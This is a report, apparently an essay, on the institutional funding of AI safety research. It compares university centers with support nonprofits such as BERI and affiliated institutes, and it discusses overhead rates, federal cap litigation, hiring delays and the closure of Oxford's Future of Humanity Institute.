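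Forecasters disagree widely about the dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead in April 2026, gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an "automated coder". That June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that the median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The student would not have finished the first year by mid-2028, would be about halfway through by mid-2030, and would have been a qualified researcher for about 17 years by 2050.

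To see how much this changes the value of training, suppose a donor can fund either an experienced engineer or a doctoral student for five years, starting in autumn 2027. Suppose also that AI safety work has value only if it is done before the forecast date. Assume that a student's work is worth half an engineer's during the degree and the same afterwards, and that half of all graduates stay in the field, paid by other employers. These numbers are only illustrative.

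| Date after which work no longer counts | Engineer-years from the engineer | Engineer-years from the student |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Mid-2030 | 2.75 | 1.4 |
| Start of 2050 | 5 | 11 |

The engineer is worth about twice as much as the student with either of the early dates, but the student is worth more than twice as much as the engineer with the late date. A donor who is unsure of the date should weigh them by their probability. On these assumptions, the student is the better choice unless the donor puts more than about 80 percent on 2030 rather than 2050. The result favors training surprisingly strongly because the donor gets the student's long career without paying for it.

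Two adjustments could change the threshold substantially. A year of work shortly before a dangerous transition might be worth several ordinary years, especially while few people work on the problem, and that would favor the engineer. But a doctoral student usually costs much less than an engineer on Transluce's advertised pay. If the student costs less than half as much, the engineer's advantage disappears even with the early dates, though only for work that a beginner can do.

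The two forecasts also concern different events, so both could be right. An automated coder is a system that could take over all the programming at a leading AI project. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a far more demanding standard, systems that outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An automated coder in 2028 would make the programming part of a doctorate much less valuable, but people who are good at choosing problems and noticing mistakes could still have decades of work.

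Resolution's founders hold something close to this view about the near future. They think machines still lack the judgment of the best human researchers, which people acquire through long experience and intensive mentoring. They also expect new ideas to be especially valuable if machines can automate much of the research. Doctoral programs offer such mentoring, so the founders' argument supports training young researchers for longer than Resolution's hiring plans suggest.

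Short timelines are therefore a reason to hire experienced people now, but only indirectly a reason to avoid universities. CSET hired such people at Georgetown. A donor in a hurry needs to know how long a university will take to accept the money and approve the first appointments.

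## The case for combining a university with a separate nonprofit

A donor who worries about delay can leave a center at its university and move only the tasks that the university slows down. Doctoral students need the university, but a web designer or an engineer on a one-year contract does not. If a separate charity hires the designers and engineers and buys the equipment, the professors can keep their university posts and their students.

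This kind of charity is called a support nonprofit and is usually small. The other way to combine a university with a separate nonprofit is an affiliated institute, a larger organization whose senior scientists also hold university posts.

### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

The best-known support nonprofit in AI safety is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity independent of UC Berkeley despite its name. (An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.) According to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017. The *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* records that he was on leave from MIRI at the time to help launch both BERI and CHAI.

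BERI began with small jobs for CHAI. It hired an event coordinator for CHAI's first workshop, which took place outside normal working hours, because Berkeley's staff could not help at short notice. It also lent CHAI a web developer. Smitha Milli, who was about to start her doctorate, had been maintaining CHAI's website herself. In a testimonial for a grant proposal by BERI (2017), she wrote that she could now email requests to the developer, who usually handled them the same day.

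Open Philanthropy recommended the $403,890 that BERI had requested. It explained in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* that academic institutions often seemed to have difficulty spending flexibly on technical, administrative and other support services. It valued BERI for providing these services to CHAI and thought BERI might later do the same for other universities.

### How a CHAI researcher gets an engineer

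Suppose a doctoral student at CHAI wants to compare her method with a published one, but nobody has released usable code for it. Writing the code herself could take months and would not earn her a paper. In its proposal, BERI argued that such work does little for a young academic's career but can be an accomplishment for an engineer who wants a job in industry.

Under the procedure BERI described in 2017, the student or her professor would take the request to BERI. BERI's executive director would consult advisers and then judge how important the work was and whether the researchers could get the same help elsewhere. BERI would then look for an engineer and try the person out on a small project, typically for two months, before offering a longer contract. It expected to try a few people for some roles before finding the right one.

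BERI signs the contract and pays the engineer from a donor's grant, while the researchers decide what they need built. BERI's employees and contractors, apart from a small core team, work inside the research groups it supports, as its deputy director explained in *BERI is Hiring*. The engineer therefore works for CHAI day to day without joining Berkeley's payroll, and the professor doesn't need Berkeley to create a post.

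Simpler requests can move much faster. In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (2022), Sawyer Bernath, who took over BERI in 2020, gave the example of hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice. BERI could also pay contractors abroad and buy from suppliers that a university did not support.

The money does not have to come from the center's main donor. BERI advertised for a full-time engineer to work with the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst on a library of Seldonian algorithms. These algorithms let a user set safety limits that a machine-learning system must respect with high probability. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grantmaker, had given BERI a grant specifically for this project. The grant covered at least a year, and any extension depended on raising more money.

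### Money for the university and money for BERI

Open Philanthropy began to divide its support for CHAI between the university and BERI. In January 2019, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, BERI received $250,000 to hire machine-learning engineers for CHAI. After talking with professors and students, Open Philanthropy had concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. Later that year it recommended another $705,000 for BERI, which covered machine-learning researchers on BERI's payroll for one year and other support for CHAI for two years. Its 2019 grant of $200,000 for CHAI's graduate students and postdoctoral researchers went to the university.

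The nonprofit BERI pays for CHAI's internships, and the interns learn from people whom Berkeley admitted and trained. According to CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019), each intern in the early cohorts had their own research project and a CHAI doctoral student who mentored them from the start of the project to publication. Open Philanthropy later recommended $500,000 over two years for BERI to provide interns with stipends, software and computing. A copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists the amount as $1,050,000 after an update in May 2025.

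These four grants total about $2.4 million, and BERI received at least one more in February 2022. The three grants to Berkeley for CHAI total more than $17 million. BERI therefore received roughly 14 cents for every dollar that went to the university, which suggests that Open Philanthropy saw BERI as a supplement to the university rather than a way to bypass it.

Other groups follow the same pattern. Open Philanthropy recommended $59,400 for BERI to support Anca Dragan's InterACT Laboratory and made a gift to Berkeley for the lab's work. For a project on AI standards and risk management, it recommended $713,000 for BERI and a separate grant for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a Berkeley research center.

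### What BERI does now

BERI had 14 university collaborations in January 2022. By the start of 2024, it was working with 37 university groups and had a full-time core staff of two. In April 2026, it counted more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and over $8.26 million in grants in 2025. It was also hiring a part-time assistant for a robotics laboratory at Princeton, for ten hours a week and initially for six months.

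BERI has also moved beyond its original role. A 2026 advertisement for a deputy director describes BERI as providing operational support and fiscal sponsorship to university groups and other projects. It could therefore host the work of a researcher who leaves a university. In the 2022 survey, one user complained that they had to move their operations to another organization after leaving the group BERI supported.

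Sponsorship also makes BERI's own work harder, because BERI must oversee the whole project rather than just check invoices, as it would when paying for a service such as web design. The new deputy director would manage project budgets, sponsorship agreements, intellectual property and contracts in several countries, which BERI said would be five or six jobs at a larger organization.

### Affiliated institutes

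BERI leaves the research agenda to the university group. Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle have their own research programs, boards and budgets.

Mila grew out of Bengio's laboratory at the Université de Montréal and is now a nonprofit whose main academic partners are that university and McGill. The Vector Institute opened in 2017 with money from the federal government, Ontario and companies, and with Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto as its chief scientific adviser. Both depend much more on governments and companies than CHAI or CSET does. AI2's origin is closer to that of CHAI and CSET, because one donor, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, created it in 2014.

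| Arrangement | Employer of the professors | Who admits the students | Who controls the nonprofit's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI with BERI | Berkeley and other universities | The universities | BERI's board and executive director |
| Mila | Its partner universities | The universities, usually once a Mila professor agrees to supervise | Mila's board |
| Vector Institute | Universities, mostly in Ontario | The universities | Vector's board |
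| AI2 | Mainly the University of Washington, with AI2 as a second employer | The university | AI2's board |

A student who wants to work at Mila must both find a supervisor there and be admitted to one of the universities, which awards the degree. Mila provides resources that a single department would struggle to pay for, such as a shared computing cluster, engineers and a building where professors from several universities work together. As a legal entity, it can also sign contracts with companies and incubate other nonprofits, as it did with LawZero before the two separated.

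AI2 relies less on its university than Mila and Vector do. It directly employs most of its researchers and engineers and takes on students as interns. Its first chief executive, Oren Etzioni, and his successor, Ali Farhadi, were both professors at the University of Washington, but the institute could keep most of its staff if that connection ended. Mila and Vector would lose nearly all their senior scientists if their partner universities withdrew. AI2's independence requires a large payroll, which the donor has to keep funding.

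The affiliated institute is the more ambitious choice for a donor because it needs a board, premises and several professors who will commit to it. A support nonprofit can start with one part-time manager and one client.

### Two employers

Anyone who works for a BERI-supported group, such as an engineer on a BERI contract, answers to both BERI and the university. BERI can end the engineer's contract, but the professor decides whether the work is good. If the two disagree, the engineer may not know whose instructions to follow. If the engineer has a complaint about the professor, BERI can move the engineer or stop its support, but only the university can discipline the professor. BERI's *Transparency* mentions a code of conduct for all BERI employees and contractors, and an outside mediator who takes anonymous complaints. These solve part of the problem.

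A 2019 California law, AB 5, complicates the use of contractors. It generally treats a worker as an employee unless the hiring organization can show, among other things, that it does not control how the person does the work. An engineer who sits with a research group and takes daily direction from it may fail that test. BERI can hire the engineer as an employee instead, and it expects its deputy director to learn the rules on contractors. But employing people means handling payroll taxes, insurance and benefits, which removes some of the simplicity that made the arrangement attractive.

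### Conflicts of interest and the university's consent

In March 2018 Critch became CHAI's first research scientist, about a year after founding BERI, the charity that was paying for help at CHAI. Such overlaps are useful at the start because the charity's founder understands what the center needs, but they make it harder for an outsider to tell whether the charity chose a project on its merits. BERI has a conflict-of-interest policy in its bylaws and has published annual reports and audited accounts. Donors can use the reports and accounts to check where the money went, though an audit cannot show whether another group would have used it better.

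Universities also have reasons to object to outside staff. They set pay scales and hiring rules partly for fairness between employees, and a charity that pays more for similar work in the same room undermines those rules. The *Requirements and Policies Manual* of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the University of California manages, bars staff from using consultants to get around employment rules or pay limits. This is the laboratory's rule rather than the campus's, and it concerns consultants whom the laboratory pays, whereas BERI hires people with its own money. Still, a campus administrator with the same worry could reasonably ask why someone who works full time for a university group is not a university employee.

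Universities limit how much professors can work elsewhere. The University of California generally allows professors on nine-month appointments 39 days a year of paid outside professional work, far too few to run an institute, so a professor who wants to do more needs leave or a formal agreement. A university can also refuse an arrangement, as Oxford did when GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, sought a dual appointment. Mila and Vector avoid this problem because their partner universities agreed to the arrangement from the start.

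Both forms of combination therefore depend on the university's consent. BERI can pay a copy editor without asking the university, but an engineer may need a desk, a university login or access to campus computers. A support nonprofit also cannot save a center that its university wants to close. BERI was developing small projects with the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, but it had no say over the Oxford contracts whose expiry closed the institute. Defenders can fairly reply that a university-hosted center without a support nonprofit is just as vulnerable to closure, and that BERI can survive the loss of any one university because it works with many.

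### Does it save time or money?

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of BERI. The best available evidence is a survey BERI ran in January 2022. BERI wrote to 58 people, at least one from each of its collaborations, and 28 replied anonymously. On average, they said that without BERI's help, 35 percent of the projects it had supported would not have happened and another 54 percent would have happened more slowly or with more effort. Only one respondent said BERI had made any projects slower or more difficult.

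Judging by these answers, BERI probably saved its users time, but the percentages probably overstate how much it helped. BERI chose mainly people it had helped recently, fewer than half of those it contacted replied, and those who had benefited most had the strongest reason to answer. The averages also give equal weight to someone with one project and someone with ten. Most importantly, BERI did not ask how many hours it had saved. In its 2017 proposal, BERI planned to track such estimates and share them confidentially with funders, so donors may know more than the public does.

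The evidence on money is weaker still, because the survey has no cost figures. In its 2017 budget, BERI asked for $162,490 for its core operations and $241,400 for contractors at CHAI, both over a year and a half. That is 67 cents of administration for every dollar of direct help. By a rough calculation, BERI would have had to save researchers about 21 hours a week to cover its core costs, if their time is worth an illustrative $100 an hour. That is plausible for a center with dozens of affiliates but far from certain. A new organization's first budget also overstates what support will cost later, when the same small team serves many groups.

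A university can sometimes provide this kind of support itself. The Kempner Institute at Harvard studies natural and artificial intelligence with the help of a $500 million commitment from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Its *Org Chart 2.3.25* (2025) lists a senior director of engineering, research software engineers and specialists in large-scale computing, alongside about 70 graduate fellows. With that much money over many years, a university can create permanent engineering jobs and keep the engineers busy. BERI makes the most sense for a professor who needs one engineer for nine months and cannot offer a permanent job.

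## Overhead and the cost of delay

An engineer's desk, payroll and legal advice cost money whether BERI or a university employs the engineer. A university recovers these costs through overhead, which it calculates by applying a rate to part of the budget, called the base.

### Rates, bases and exclusions

Each US university negotiates its overhead rate on federal research grants with a government department, usually Health and Human Services. Georgetown University charges 56 percent for on-campus research under an agreement dated May 2026. Berkeley's rate is 60.5 percent under an agreement of April 2024, according to *Contracts & Grants*, a staff page of the Lawrence Hall of Science, the university's public science center. The University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025) lists Berkeley's 2001–02 rate as 50.4 percent. When a rate expires,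 the university keeps charging it provisionally until the two sides agree on a new one.

The base for overhead is usually smaller than the budget. On federal grants, Georgetown leaves out student tuition, equipment that costs $5,000 or more, building alterations, rent for off-campus premises, patient care and payments to participants. It charges overhead on only the first $25,000 of each subaward, which is money the university passes to another institution for part of the work. Newer agreements raise that limit to $50,000, as in Case Western Reserve University's *CWRU has a new Facilities & Administrative rate*.

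Suppose a federal project at Georgetown has direct costs of $500,000, including $60,000 for tuition and $140,000 for servers. The 56 percent overhead rate applies only to the other $300,000, so the charge is $168,000, or 33.6 percent of the direct costs. Buying servers costs less in overhead than renting the same computing power from a cloud company, because universities usually treat rented computing as an ordinary service and charge overhead on it, though some waive the charge.

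National figures show a similar gap. Higher Ed Dive's *Trump officials plan to shift more research funding to individual scientists* gives an average negotiated rate of 58 percent in 2024 for institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. But according to the agency's notice on indirect costs (NIH 2025), it paid about $9 billion in overhead on $26 billion of direct research costs in fiscal year 2023. That is about 35 percent. Exclusions probably explain much of the difference, though some types of grant also carry lower rates.

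### What foundations pay

Private foundations usually pay much less. Georgetown charges them a standard rate of 15 percent and considers requests to reduce it. The rate applies to the whole direct budget unless the funder requires exclusions, so a foundation would pay $75,000 in overhead on the $500,000 project above.

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* allows a university to charge at most 10 percent of direct costs for overhead, and the main recipient may not charge overhead on subgrants to others. The second rule matters for a center such as CHAI, whose founding grant named researchers at three universities. The funder had the same limit when it was called Open Philanthropy, but a version of the policy from that time did not include the rule on subgrants.

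Other foundations pay widely varying overhead rates. A list for fundraisers at Carnegie Mellon University gives 20 percent for the Ford Foundation, a maximum of 10 percent for the Gates Foundation's education and life sciences grants, and nothing for some local foundations. Government bodies do not all pay the federal rate either. The University of California raised its rate for California state agencies from 35 to 40 percent in July 2026, according to UC Irvine's *State of California Indirect Cost Rate*.

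The next table shows how much of a $1,000,000 award is left for direct costs, calculated as *award* / (1 + *rate*). This formula assumes that the rate applies to all direct costs. The nonprofit's 20 percent rate is also an assumption, since such groups have no standard rate.

| Assumed arrangement | Rate on direct costs | Left for research | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, Coefficient Giving's maximum | 10% | $909,091 | $90,909 |
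| University, Georgetown's foundation rate | 15% | $869,565 | $130,435 |
| Nonprofit that spends 20% of its budget on administration | 25% | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| University, Georgetown's federal rate | 56% | $641,026 | $358,974 |
| University, Berkeley's federal rate, rounded | 60% | $625,000 | $375,000 |

The nonprofit spends 20 percent of its budget on administration, which equals 25 percent of its research spending ($200,000 for every $800,000). To reach Georgetown's federal rate, a nonprofit would have to spend about 36 percent of its budget on administration. A very small organization could spend that much, because it needs an accountant and a lawyer however few researchers it has.

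At first sight, a donor gets about $109,000 more research per million dollars from a university with a 10 percent overhead rate than from the nonprofit, but much more from the nonprofit if the university charges its federal rate.

### Who pays the difference

A foundation's low rate does not reduce what the university spends on heating, accounting and legal advice. If those costs really came to 56 percent of direct costs, a $1 million award at the 10 percent limit would leave the university about $418,000 short. The university would have to cover the gap with tuition, endowment income, state funding or unrestricted gifts.

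That figure is probably too high for an AI policy center. A negotiated rate is an average over the whole campus, including chemistry laboratories with expensive ventilation, while a policy researcher mainly needs office space. Georgetown's rate for off-campus research is 26 percent, which is also the most that federal rules let a university charge for administration. The other 30 points of its on-campus rate pay for buildings and equipment. If a center rented its own office and paid the rent from the grant, the shortfall on the same award would be closer to $145,000, which is still more than the donor's contribution to overhead.

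Universities accept such losses partly because grants bring other benefits. UKRI, the main British research funder, generally pays 80 percent of a project's full cost. RAND's *Modelling changes to UKRI's Full Economic Costing policy* (2026) predicts that leading universities would be relatively insensitive to a change in that percentage, because grants also bring prestige and career advantages, but it describes these findings as exploratory. A university with less money to spare might well decline a grant that costs it money.

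Some universities now recover the difference from the project itself. In November 2025, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences began a pilot that sets a minimum overhead rate of 15 percent on foundation awards. Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs* lets the faculty accept money from a funder with a lower limit only if it can recover the shortfall in another way, such as by charging part of a professor's ordinary salary to the grant. A funder with a 10 percent limit still pays no more than 10 percent in overhead, but it also covers some salary that Harvard would otherwise have paid, so less of the grant pays for additional research.

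A center can also put its own administrators in the direct budget. Coefficient Giving defines indirect costs as general expenses that an organization has not allocated to a specific project, so a finance manager who works only for the center could count as a direct cost. CSET has several operations staff of its own. A donor who compares only overhead rates would miss these costs. If a center receives $1 million at the 10 percent rate and spends $109,091 of its direct money on administrators, it has $800,000 left for research, the same as the nonprofit in the table.

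Gifts may carry fees too. According to Brandeis University's *Gift Overhead Assessment*, if a donor disallows the charge on an eligible gift, the department that benefits must cover it from its other funds, which a center with a single donor may not have.

Donors can avoid some of this bargaining by publishing an overhead limit and applying it to every recipient. The University of Utah accepts such limits from foundations, but a donor who asks for a special discount can't rely on that policy.

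Universities reply that overhead pays for things researchers need. UT Southwestern, a medical school in Dallas, explained its new 66 percent rate in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Regarding the Transition to the New F&A Rates*, listing space, utilities, shared equipment, administrators' pay and maintenance. The charge also helps fund libraries, lawyers who review contracts, and staff who check that research follows the rules on human subjects and export controls. An AI center uses all of these, and a freestanding nonprofit has to buy its own or do without.

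Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accepts part of this. In the report that Higher Ed Dive covered in July 2026, he wrote that overhead funds a mix of "legitimate shared infrastructure and growing administrative bloat". A negotiated rate does not show how much of overhead is bloat, because it is based on what a university spends rather than what it needs to spend.

### The attempt to cap federal overhead

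In February 2025 NIH announced that it would pay no more than 15 percent for overhead. The first Trump administration had proposed a 10 percent cap in 2017, but Congress rejected it, according to Harvard Magazine's *U.S. Appeals Court Preserves NIH Research Funding*. This time the agency acted without Congress. The Departments of Energy and Defense and the National Science Foundation followed with their own 15 percent caps.

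States, universities and their associations sued, and district courts blocked all four caps. On January 5, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the ruling against NIH on two grounds, which the law firm Venable explained in *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026). Language that Congress had put in the health department's annual spending law since 2018 prohibited the cap, and the cap also conflicted with the department's own regulations. The government did not take the case to the Supreme Court, and it dropped its appeals in the other three cases, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026). (FABBS is a federation of scientific societies in psychology and neuroscience.)

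The Defense Department had copied a policy that courts had already blocked, without addressing their rulings. In August 2026 a judge ordered it to pay $450,447 of the Association of American Universities' legal fees, as National Law Review's *When Agencies Play Ostrich* describes. Setty (2026) reported in October, in *DOD Seeks 1st Circ. Relief Over Fee Award In Grant Cap Case*, that the department had appealed the order. The appeal concerns the fees and would not restore the cap.

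University associations have proposed a replacement, the FAIR model, which would use more detailed budgets and accounts to show what each project costs the institution. They want Congress to introduce it across the government over two years, keeping the present system until every agency is ready. University of California president Milliken, Berkeley chancellor Lyons and colleagues asked Congress in a letter to support it. For fiscal year 2026, Congress kept the existing system and told agencies to discuss alternatives, including FAIR, with its appropriations committees.

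The White House is still trying to lower overhead. In May 2026 its budget office proposed new grant rules under which agencies would prefer institutions with lower indirect cost rates, "all else being equal". The proposal, which Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Federal Grant-Making Rules* (2026) summarizes, would also have political appointees review grants and treat scientific peer review as advisory. A temporary spending law that Trump signed on September 2 stops the budget office from finalizing the rules before December 11. But the Education Department and the National Science Foundation have proposed similar rules, according to Knott's *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026).

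As of late November 2026, universities still charge the government their negotiated rates, and Congress has not decided what happens after December 11. According to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the Senate's spending bills for fiscal year 2027 would require agencies to keep using the rates negotiated for 2024. The bills would not repeal or pause the budget office's proposal. The president's budget request for that year again includes the 15 percent cap.

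None of these measures limits what a private donor pays, and Coefficient Giving's limit is already lower than the government's failed cap. The measures could still hurt donor-funded centers, however. For each $1 million of direct costs in the base, a cut from 56 to 15 percent would cost a university $410,000. A university that had to cover many such losses would have less money to subsidize foundation grants, and might set a minimum rate like Harvard's or charge centers for their rooms. The effect would be greatest at centers whose professors also depend on federal grants, as Russell did before CHAI opened. A freestanding nonprofit that takes only private money would be largely unaffected.

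### What a late hire costs

If an engineer joins a 24-month project six months late and the deadline is fixed, the project loses a quarter of the engineer's planned work. The donor may save the unspent salary, but money returned after the deadline can't buy the missing work.

The next table applies that loss to the $1 million award. It assumes that everyone on the project starts equally late, that work is worth what it costs, and that work done after month 24 has no value.

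| Assumed arrangement | No delay | Three months late | Six months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| University at 10% | $909,000 | $795,000 | $682,000 |
| Nonprofit at the equivalent of 25% | $800,000 | $700,000 | $600,000 |
| University at 56% | $641,000 | $561,000 | $481,000 |

If the nonprofit starts on time, a delay of 2.9 months erases the advantage of the university charging 10 percent overhead. On a five-year project, it would take a delay of 7.2 months to erase the same advantage. Delay is therefore a stronger argument against a university when the project is short, such as testing a model before its release, than when a center has long-term funding.

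The loss is smaller if the donor allows an extension, because the engineer can then work the full 24 months and finish half a year later. The only loss is then from the delay itself. That might be very little for a mathematical result, but advice on a bill is worth almost nothing after the vote.

The loss from a delay can also be larger, because people wait for each other. Suppose a project has four people and 96 person-months of planned work. If one engineer is six months late and the other three people can work normally, the project loses about 6 percent of the total. If the other three need the engineer's software and can do only half their work until it arrives, they lose another nine months between them, and the loss rises to almost 16 percent.

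The delays in these examples are assumed, and the available figures do not show how much slower a university is than a nonprofit. The Future of Humanity Institute's staff needed 308 emails to release one grant at Oxford, but that count does not show how many days it took. The person BERI hired in two days was a research assistant for a month, a much simpler appointment than a permanent engineer.

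Funders also cause delays. NIH took about 44 days longer to award grants in 2025 than it had before, according to NPR figures cited in The Wesleyan Argus' *Trump Administration Continues to Delay “DEI” Research Grants, STEM Professors Talk Impacts* (2026). That delay would use up 6 percent of a two-year project with a fixed end date, whether at a university or a freestanding center. A private donor can avoid this part of the wait, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution.

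A new nonprofit without a fiscal sponsor may also start late, because it has to set up its own administration before it can employ anyone. An established university already has an administration but may take months to approve a post. A donor could compare the options most fairly by measuring the time from signed grant to first day of work for recent hires at the particular university and at an existing nonprofit or sponsor.

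## Faculty governance and academic freedom

Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had complaints about Oxford beyond slow payments. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, could stop FHI from hiring or raising money, and from 2020 it did both. Former staff disagree about whether the faculty or FHI's own leaders were more to blame.

### From a record grant to a closure

FHI began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and had little choice of funders. Anders Sandberg, who worked there from 2006 until it closed, recalled in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills, and that faculty members from outside the institute sat on the panels that appointed them. Between 2005 and 2016 about a fifth of FHI's money came from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted research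 on the risks of insurers all relying on the same catastrophe models.

Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was the largest in the faculty's history at the time, and the institute grew to about 40 staff. The grant left FHI free to choose its own topics, but every new post still had to go through the faculty's administrators, who had limited capacity for hiring and later stopped most of it. FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million.

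Carrick Flynn, who did administrative work at FHI, said he dealt with the 308 emails about one grant after both the funder and the university had approved the money. The emails date from this period of growth or earlier. Flynn was commenting on the EA Forum, where Pablo (2024) had posted extracts from Sandberg's report in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*.

During the first wave of COVID-19, FHI researchers built a forecasting service that reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the work, wanted to expand it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that accepting it through the university proved too difficult, partly because the project would have used it to hire outside software engineers. A support nonprofit such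 as BERI exists to make this kind of hire. The expansion never happened, so nobody can know how much governments would have used the forecasts.

In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. It occasionally made exceptions after negotiation, but FHI could not replace most of the people who left. By June 2022 its headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough 2025) reports that in 2019 some staff listed threats to the institute's survival in a shared document, and that many of them named administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze.

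FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university did not take this well. Staff also discussed hiring a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed the research, moving FHI to one of Oxford's colleges, transferring it to the physics faculty, and leaving Oxford altogether. None of these plans succeeded. Staff suspected that the philosophy faculty had sabotaged the transfer to physics, but Ough gives no evidence beyond their suspicion. Staff were reluctant to give up their association with Oxford.

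In January 2023 Bostrom published, and apologized for, a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and for about seven months he could not contact his colleagues or work for FHI. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university also said that the email had nothing to do with the later decision to close FHI. The relationship was already bad before the email came out. A contributor to *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a discussion on the EA Forum, said they had taken part in a review of FHI's position within Oxford before then, and called its relationship with the university "highly dysfunctional".

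The faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who wanted his computer back. FHI closed on April 16.

Oxford's public explanation was brief. The Oxford Times quoted a spokesperson as saying that the university regularly considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research", and that "After such consideration, the decision was made to close the Future of Humanity Institute." In a statement to the student newspaper Cherwell, the university called the decision "difficult". Bostrom told Ough that the reason he received was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute.

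### Two explanations for the closure

Bostrom and Sandberg mainly blame the faculty's bureaucracy. In Bostrom's caricature, a philosophy faculty appoints someone to teach ancient philosophy and replaces that person 40 years later. FHI wanted to change topics often and hire quickly. It also employed more non-philosophers than philosophers, so it was asking a philosophy faculty to appoint computer scientists and biologists. Sandberg wrote that it was nearly impossible to make senior appointments from other disciplines or to hire anyone without a conventional academic career.

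The faculty and FHI also valued different work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. Large unrestricted grants widened this gap because FHI no longer needed conventional papers to win its next grant.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who spent four years at FHI and managed its administration, disagreed, writing that in his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In the discussion under Pablo's post, he wrote that Bostrom's poor management of the relationship with Oxford was probably the biggest single cause of the closure. Flynn wrote in the same discussion that Oxford had killed FHI.

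Both could be right about different periods. Ó hÉigeartaigh said FHI could have fixed the problems in its early years, but that they might have become impossible to fix later. He thought he had partly repaired relations with the faculty while he was there, at least for a time.

Some of FHI's offenses were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and traveled without risk assessments. The institute bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. FHI's staff saw such rules as petty, but the university was their legal employer and might have had to answer for an injured traveler or a leak of personal data.

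People who admired Bostrom also criticized his management. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, which Bostrom thought set FHI back by about a year. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was useful in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute that faced difficult politics.

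Sandberg conceded part of this in his report. He wrote that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages. He also thought FHI had failed to replace its informal structure smoothly as it grew.

Almost all these witnesses worked at FHI. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with its standard statement. Most of what is known about the faculty's side therefore comes from FHI alumni, some of whom sympathize with the faculty.

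The institute's management probably explains much of why the faculty lost patience, but that impatience mattered so much only because a university hosted the institute. A freestanding nonprofit with an equally uncooperative director might have annoyed its funders, but it could have kept hiring with the money it had.

Sandberg wrote that dismissing people at a university was almost impossible, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended about 30 percent of them. This allowed Bostrom to take a chance on unusual people and let go of those who did not suit the work. It also meant the faculty could later close the institute by waiting for the contracts to expire.

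### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is the closest comparison to FHI within Oxford. It belonged to the same faculty, later worked in the same building, and also had Open Philanthropy as a major funder. It opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a commitment of another £2 million from two private donors, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. It studied how people who want to do the most good should choose among the world's problems.

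GPI fitted the faculty's idea of research much better than FHI did. Its philosophers published in journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and its economics program sent young researchers on to Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. According to former FHI employees, GPI could still hire while FHI could not. GPI also found a new director, Eva Vivalt, who wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* about taking leave from the University of Toronto.

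Donors could pay for some of GPI's needs without sending the money through the faculty. Open Philanthropy recommended £2,065,000 for GPI's operating costs through Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity that also sponsored GovAI. Two later grants, together worth £2,395,000, went through both that charity and Oxford.

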